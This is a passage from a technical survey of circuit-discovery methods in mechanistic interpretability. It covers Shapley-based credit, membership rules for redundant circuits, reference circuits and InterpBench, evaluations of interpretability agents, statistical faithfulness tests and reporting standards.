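In the two-step study, by contrast, replacing the neurons' values with those from an unrelated question typically reduced the answer's lead by 85 to 92%. Those neurons carry information that varies between questions, but much of the effect comes from losing the right values and doesn't require the "Simba" ones.

### Sharing credit between substitutes

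Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a circuit, the method adds components one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it joins:

φ(j) = average over all orders of [ V(earlier components and j) − V(earlier components) ]

V is the performance of a set of components when all others are ablated. In the A-or-B example, let V be 1 for a faithful circuit and 0 for the empty one. A contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so φ(A) is the average, 0.5, and so is φ(B). Unlike single ablation, the method gives both components a nonzero score.

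However, each copy's credit shrinks as the number of copies grows. With ten interchangeable pathways, each gets 0.1, and a cut-off of 0.2 would exclude them all. Shapley values also credit components that are idle in a normal run. In the backup example, N gets (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 and K gets (1.6 + 0)/2 = 0.8. That is reasonable for identifying components the network could use, but misleading for identifying those it does use.

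*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average contribution with the minimum, because a redundant member can get a positive average. The minimum is 0.4 for N and 0 for K, so the rule keeps N, the head that normally produces the behaviour, and drops K, its backup. But the minimum is 0 for both A and B, because each is redundant given the other, so the rule drops both and destroys the behaviour.

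The guarantee that a minimum of zero means redundancy holds only if a component that adds nothing to a set also adds nothing to any larger set containing it. Two components that work only as a pair violate this condition, since each adds nothing alone but contributes once the other is present. Such pairs are likely in a network where heads pass information to one another. Computing exact Shapley values also requires evaluating every subset, so beyond small groups like Yavuz's, researchers have to sample the orders in which components are added.

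### Deciding which components are members

If several circuits are acceptable, researchers have to choose a rule for which components count as members. In the A-or-B example, requiring a component to be in every minimal circuit gives no members. Requiring it to be in at least one minimal circuit gives A and B, as does taking the union of all faithful circuits. A graded rule scores each component by the fraction of circuits that contain it. A and B each score 1/2 if only minimal circuits are counted and 2/3 if all faithful circuits are.

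Adding two components makes the differences clearer. D reads the input and passes it to A and B, and C copies D without affecting the output. The minimal circuits are now {D, A} and {D, B}. There are six faithful circuits, because D can be combined with A, B or both, and each combination can come with or without C.

| Rule | D | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every minimal circuit | yes | no | no | no |
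| In some minimal circuit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| In the union of all faithful circuits | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Share of minimal circuits | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of all faithful circuits | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Components that belong to every minimal circuit are bottlenecks, like D, but they may not form a working circuit on their own. Including every component that belongs to at least one minimal circuit seems the best default, because it captures the substitutes and leaves out the idle component, C. The union of all faithful circuits also includes components that are merely harmless, and C has a share of 1/2 in the last row even though it does nothing.

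For a real network, nobody can list all minimal circuits, so researchers apply these rules to the circuits they have found. In Chen's 20 IOI runs with the penalty, the "every circuit" rule gives 11 edges and the union gives 7,382, nearly a quarter of the graph. Further runs can only lower the first number and raise the second. Shares also depend on the search, because a method that happens to favour A might include it in 90% of its circuits.

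The share of circuits that include a component also doesn't show which components replace each other. If A and B each appear in half of the circuits, they might always appear together or never appear together. Reporting "D, and either A or B" makes clear that A and B are alternatives, and it fits on one line when there are few alternatives.

### Whether a shared description makes the problem harmless

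Some researchers reply that having several equally good circuits doesn't matter if the circuits share a higher-level description. {A} and {B} both copy the input, and which one carries the copy makes little difference to an explanation. The phantom specialisation found in copying tasks supports this reply, since circuits with different edges worked on each other's prompts.

The XOR networks are a counterexample, because the algorithms themselves differed. The three-edge IOI circuit may be another. Counting names and tracking which name is repeated give the same answer on the standard sentences, but they should give different answers if "Mary" also appears twice. Running each circuit and the full model on such sentences would test whether they share a description.

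Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to write the description down. It compares two models by making variants of each, changing only parts outside its known circuit. In each of n rounds, the test asks of both models whether its activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other model's. If s is the number of times the answer is yes,

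congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use the same algorithm, each comparison should have close to an even chance of going either way, so s is about n and congruity is near 1. If a model always resembles its own variants more than another model's, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

The researchers tested congruity on small transformers built to detect whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Models with the same hand-written algorithm had high congruity. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with models that used counting algorithms. On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

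No one has yet shown that the test works for two circuits inside one model. Sun and Toneva also need a circuit before they can make variants, so if several circuits are acceptable, the result may depend on which one they start from.

Even when circuits share a description, the choice between them matters for some purposes. In the A-or-B model, both components always hold the same value, so monitoring either one is enough, but removing the behaviour requires knowing about both, because deleting A alone leaves the output unchanged.

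## Checking a group against reference circuits, controls and its own label

If several circuits fit a behaviour equally well, researchers could choose between them using a list of the components that belong in the circuit, but nobody has such a list for an ordinary trained network. Researchers have therefore compared their results with circuits that others worked out by hand, or with artificial networks whose circuits they know. They have also developed tests that don't need a list.

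### Published circuits as answer keys

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduced ACDC, treats circuit discovery as a classification problem. Edges in a published circuit count as positive and all other edges as negative, which gives two scores:

true positive rate = published edges found / all published edges

false positive rate = other edges included / all other edges

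Varying a method's threshold produces a curve of the share of published edges it includes against the share of other edges it includes. The area under the curve is 1 if the method ranks every published edge above every other edge, and about 0.5 if it ranks edges at random.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the hand-made reference circuit. The reference circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has 1,041 edges. A false positive rate of 1% on IOI would mean about 310 wrong edges, so a method can have a good ROC curve and still return a circuit with many mistakes.

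The comparison with the reference circuit showed that the discovery methods missed the Negative Name Movers when they judged edges by the logit difference. With KL divergence, they found these heads only at very low thresholds. A score that rewards performance on the task would not have revealed this failure.

However, the reference circuit may itself be wrong. The ACDC paper warns that hand-built circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, later removed about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A discovery method that left those edges out would score lower against the reference circuit, even though it had found a better circuit.

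A circuit can also contain most of the reference circuit's nodes and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. A single missing edge can greatly reduce faithfulness while hardly changing an overlap score. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits probably failed in part because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

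Hanna and colleagues therefore recommended measuring faithfulness directly. The 2025 MIB benchmark ranks methods mainly by faithfulness and measures the recovery of edges only in a model trained to contain a known circuit. But a faithful circuit may be incomplete, for example because it lacks the negative heads. Wang's team tested completeness by ablating the same components in the circuit and in the full model, which should respond similarly if the circuit is complete. This test takes many runs, and Hanna and colleagues point out that it is unclear which ablations to try.

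### Networks with known circuits

Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler decides which component performs each step, researchers know the circuit in advance. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a collection of models called InterpBench adds a training stage. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that this stage trains a new transformer to respond to swapped activations as the compiled one does, and penalises any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. The trained model has fairly realistic weights and a known circuit.

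With these networks, researchers can count a method's errors without relying on judgement. They can also check the tests themselves. Two compiled circuits passed all three of Shi and colleagues' strictest tests, which shows that the tests can be passed.

A good result on a compiled network may not carry over to a language model. ACDC recovered the compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from corrupted inputs. In GPT-2 small, however, zeroing gave Wang's team noisy results.

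The known circuits are also small and have sharp boundaries. The 84 InterpBench circuits that Khan and colleagues used have 1.94 components on average and perform tasks such as counting and sorting. Ordinary training doesn't penalize effects outside a circuit, so a language model can have backups, shared MLP blocks and many components with weak effects. A method that does well on InterpBench can find a sharp boundary, but it may not produce a sensible one where effects weaken gradually.

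### Groups made by AI agents

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used published circuits to check explanations and groupings of components. Claude Opus 4.1 was given the members of six circuits and 20 prompts for each task. The agent studied one component at a time. It examined attention patterns, converted intermediate activations into token predictions, and patched in activations from other prompts, including prompts it wrote itself. After each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, until it settled on a description. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, separately for each token position and without further experiments.

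The researchers scored the results in three ways:

- **Component descriptions.** GPT-5 reads the description of each component and picks the published group that fits it best. The score is the share it matches correctly.
- **Group descriptions.** GPT-5 does the same with the description of each group, and the score is the share of the group's members that belong to the published group it picks.
- **Membership.** This score ignores descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in the way that makes the most components match, and reports the share that do.

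Suppose the published groups are {P, Q, R} and {S, T}, and the agent's are {P, Q} and {R, S, T}. The best pairing matches four of the five components, so the membership score is 0.8. With two groups on each side, the score can't fall below 0.5, because each component matches under one of the two possible pairings, so the better pairing matches at least half of them. The Greater-Than circuit has only two published groups, so a score slightly above 0.5 would be weak evidence that the groupings agree.

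The agent often agreed with the published analyses, though not perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of experimental results in a single pass, did about as well.

Some disagreements came from problems with the reference labels. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in a test on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

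Agreement was also hard to interpret, because Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering them too. Claude didn't mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original terms, so its output gave little sign of the problem. To see whether it used the evidence, the researchers mixed the real results with randomly permuted ones:

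(1 − α) · real result + α · permuted result

Accuracy dropped substantially when the noise level α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the performance. Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels, either because Claude remembered the answers or because the real pattern was still visible.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published groups. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers first swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, and then, separately, those that determine what they write:

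distance = ½ (√JSD(attend) + √JSD(write))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a swap changes the next-token probabilities. The table shows the silhouette scores for these distances, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Published groups | Agent, mean | Single pass, mean | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
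| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, but some are barely separated from one another. The measure can also mislead, because two heads with little effect on the output will seem interchangeable even if they do different things, and heads in distant layers may seem different only because their inputs are encoded differently.

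Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by using InterpBench models and leaving out IOI. They used the source programs to assign each of 163 components one of five roles: mapper, combiner, aggregator, indicator or router. For example, one model computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The MLP block that detects "x" is an indicator, and an attention head in the next layer is an aggregator.

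The HyVE agent forms a hypothesis about each component, tests it by experiment, and receives the list of possible roles only at the end. With four language models, it chose the right role for 67 to 79% of components. Labeling every component a mapper would be right 44% of the time. HyVE's written descriptions scored only 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1, so it often chose the right role but described the component's work incorrectly or incompletely.

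HyVE's hypotheses usually followed from its observations, and most of its problems came in testing them. Some experiments tested only part of a hypothesis, and with GPT-5.4 only 52% of code runs finished without an error. But an agent can score well by guessing from the examples. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, skipping the tests lowered role accuracy only from 79% to 73%. On 31 of the circuits, the general-purpose agent Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, although it ran a causal experiment on only 15 of them and never loaded the model for four.

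The researchers also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best at identifying tasks on InterpBench, described only one correctly because it often treated signals that correlated with the answer as causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's low score here is a reason not to rely on InterpBench scores alone.

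### Formal tests that need no key

Shi and colleagues turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. The test allows a deviation of 0.1 from one half. Failing it rules out the claim that the circuit performs the task just as the model does.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. If they are still related, the circuit doesn't contain everything relevant to the task.
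- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's output by more than removing a useless edge would. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its edges. This test can refute the claim that every member is needed.

The tests covered six circuits, including the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

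| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit that fails can still be useful. The equivalence test is oddly strict because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 above it on half of the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass. Passing is weak evidence if there are few prompts, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show that it falls short. The researchers didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

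The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so two edges that can replace each other would both seem unnecessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead uses "minimality" to mean the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains, which measures size but doesn't show whether any edge is redundant.

Two looser tests compare the circuit with random ones. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat 96 to pass at the 5% level. This guards against overrating a faithfulness score that most circuits of that size would reach. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did well, beating even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The *partial necessity* test checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one.

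Other papers use "sufficient" differently. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests whether intervening on a group's activations is enough to control which verb form the model ranks higher. It does not use the usual faithfulness test because the "rest of the circuit" is hard to define for a single component. A group that can control an answer in this way might not be able to produce it alone.

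### Choosing the control

The result of a necessity test depends on which random groups researchers use for comparison. When Shi and colleagues drew random circuits from edges outside the real circuit, ablating the real circuit did more damage than ablating a random one for all four circuits from trained models. When they drew random circuits from the whole model instead, ablating the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

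With random controls matched in number and type, Li and Subramani define

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.6 when the control is removed and to 0.15 when the circuit is removed, necessity is 0.5. Matching the control to the circuit by component type keeps researchers from attributing damage to the circuit that would come from removing any equal number of MLP blocks. The circuits for Boolean expressions had low necessity, although the same heads and MLP blocks recurred on most prompts.

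*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent whether something is alive. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. The researchers then removed the circuit, ran the discovery method again and found no strong backup. This makes it less likely that another circuit could do the same job, though the method could have missed one.

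Sufficiency needs a control of its own. Suppose a researcher keeps six neurons in a layer, ablates the others, and the prediction survives. The six neurons seem sufficient, but the prediction might have survived without them too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the KL divergence from the normal prediction in three cases:

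| What the researchers ablate in the chosen layers | Divergence if the group is responsible |
|---|---|
| The group | large |
| All MLP neurons except the group and those that are always on | small |
| All MLP neurons except those that are always on | large |

If the divergence in the last row is small, the prediction doesn't depend on those layers' neurons, and the group's apparent sufficiency means nothing.

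A control can also swap in activations from another prompt. This keeps the activations realistic but changes the information in them, so it can distinguish neurons that carry the answer from neurons that supply a constant signal. It did so for the capital-city questions in the twelve-neuron study.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) uses swaps to look for the smallest sufficient set of heads in six language models with 144 heads each. In five of them, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs had an interchange accuracy (roughly, how often a swap has the predicted effect) above 90%, so a strict criterion can leave only one set of a given size. But later in one model's training, the best pair's interchange accuracy crossed a 95% threshold twice while task accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%, so the reported size of a circuit can change when the behaviour hardly does.

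A drawback of swaps is that the damage they cause doesn't measure how much of the task the circuit performs. For IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues found that swapping the circuit's activations did more damage than swapping the whole model's. Swapping everything gives the model's output on the other prompt, while swapping only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which may disrupt later components.

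Finally, researchers can run the discovery method on a network that lacks the ability being studied. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* did this with "reset" versions of a model that continues repeated sequences. All the methods did better on the trained model, but two older pruning methods also made some progress on the reset one. These two may therefore be more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

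### Testing the label

A group can pass all of these tests and still have the wrong label. To test a label, researchers use it to predict something they haven't yet looked at.

One way to check a group's label is to use it to predict what activates the group. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues have a language model write a description of a supernode. Another model, given only the description and the prompts, predicts how much each token contributes to the supernode's activity. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured values. They score a second description the same way, by predicting which next tokens the supernode promotes or suppresses.

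For eight groups in the state-capitals circuit, human and automatic labels predicted the inputs about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The automatic labels predicted the outputs better (0.81 against 0.65), but they had an advantage because the method kept the best of several candidates and scored them on the same prompts used to write them. The human label "state" had a correlation of 0.93 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs, so a label can describe what triggers a group without describing what the group does. Scoring each group with another group's label would show whether the labels are specific or merely plausible for any group.

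Researchers can also test a label by predicting the effect of steering. If the MLP block in the running-fraction model really detects "x", copying its activation from an "x" token to another token should change the fraction as if that token were an "x". HyVE planned this experiment in both directions. It also had a weaker plan, which was to ablate the most active neurons and check for an effect. Almost any label would be consistent with an effect, because ablating important neurons usually harms performance.

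New prompts show how widely a label applies. Haklay and colleagues' agent tested a head in the IOI circuit on sentences with other verbs, sentences about companies instead of people, and sentences in which both people act. Prompts that should not activate the group are just as useful. If a group labelled "cities in Texas" also responds to cities in Ohio, "cities" may be the better label. The label "previous-token head" might still be accurate for the head in Pythia-160M on IOI prompts, but it would have to include that limit.

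### What to report

Readers need six pieces of information to judge a group. Researchers should fix the first four before they look at the test prompts, so they can't pick the setting that gives the best result. The example column describes the neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one component, and whether token positions are separate | Single MLP neurons, before the projection back down |
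| Score | The method, measure of success and corrupted inputs | EAP-IG, with a minimally altered prompt that has a different answer |
| Cut-off | The rule for membership and the resulting size | Top 10% on each prompt, then neurons found on at least 50% of prompts |
| Null model | What the control groups match, and the kind of ablation | The same number of random neurons from outside the circuit, set to zero |
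| Stability | How membership changes with new prompts and settings | The circuit covers a median of 3.9% of each prompt's own circuit |
| Alternatives found | Other groups that pass, and how hard anyone looked for them | RelP's circuits for the same tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.16 with these |
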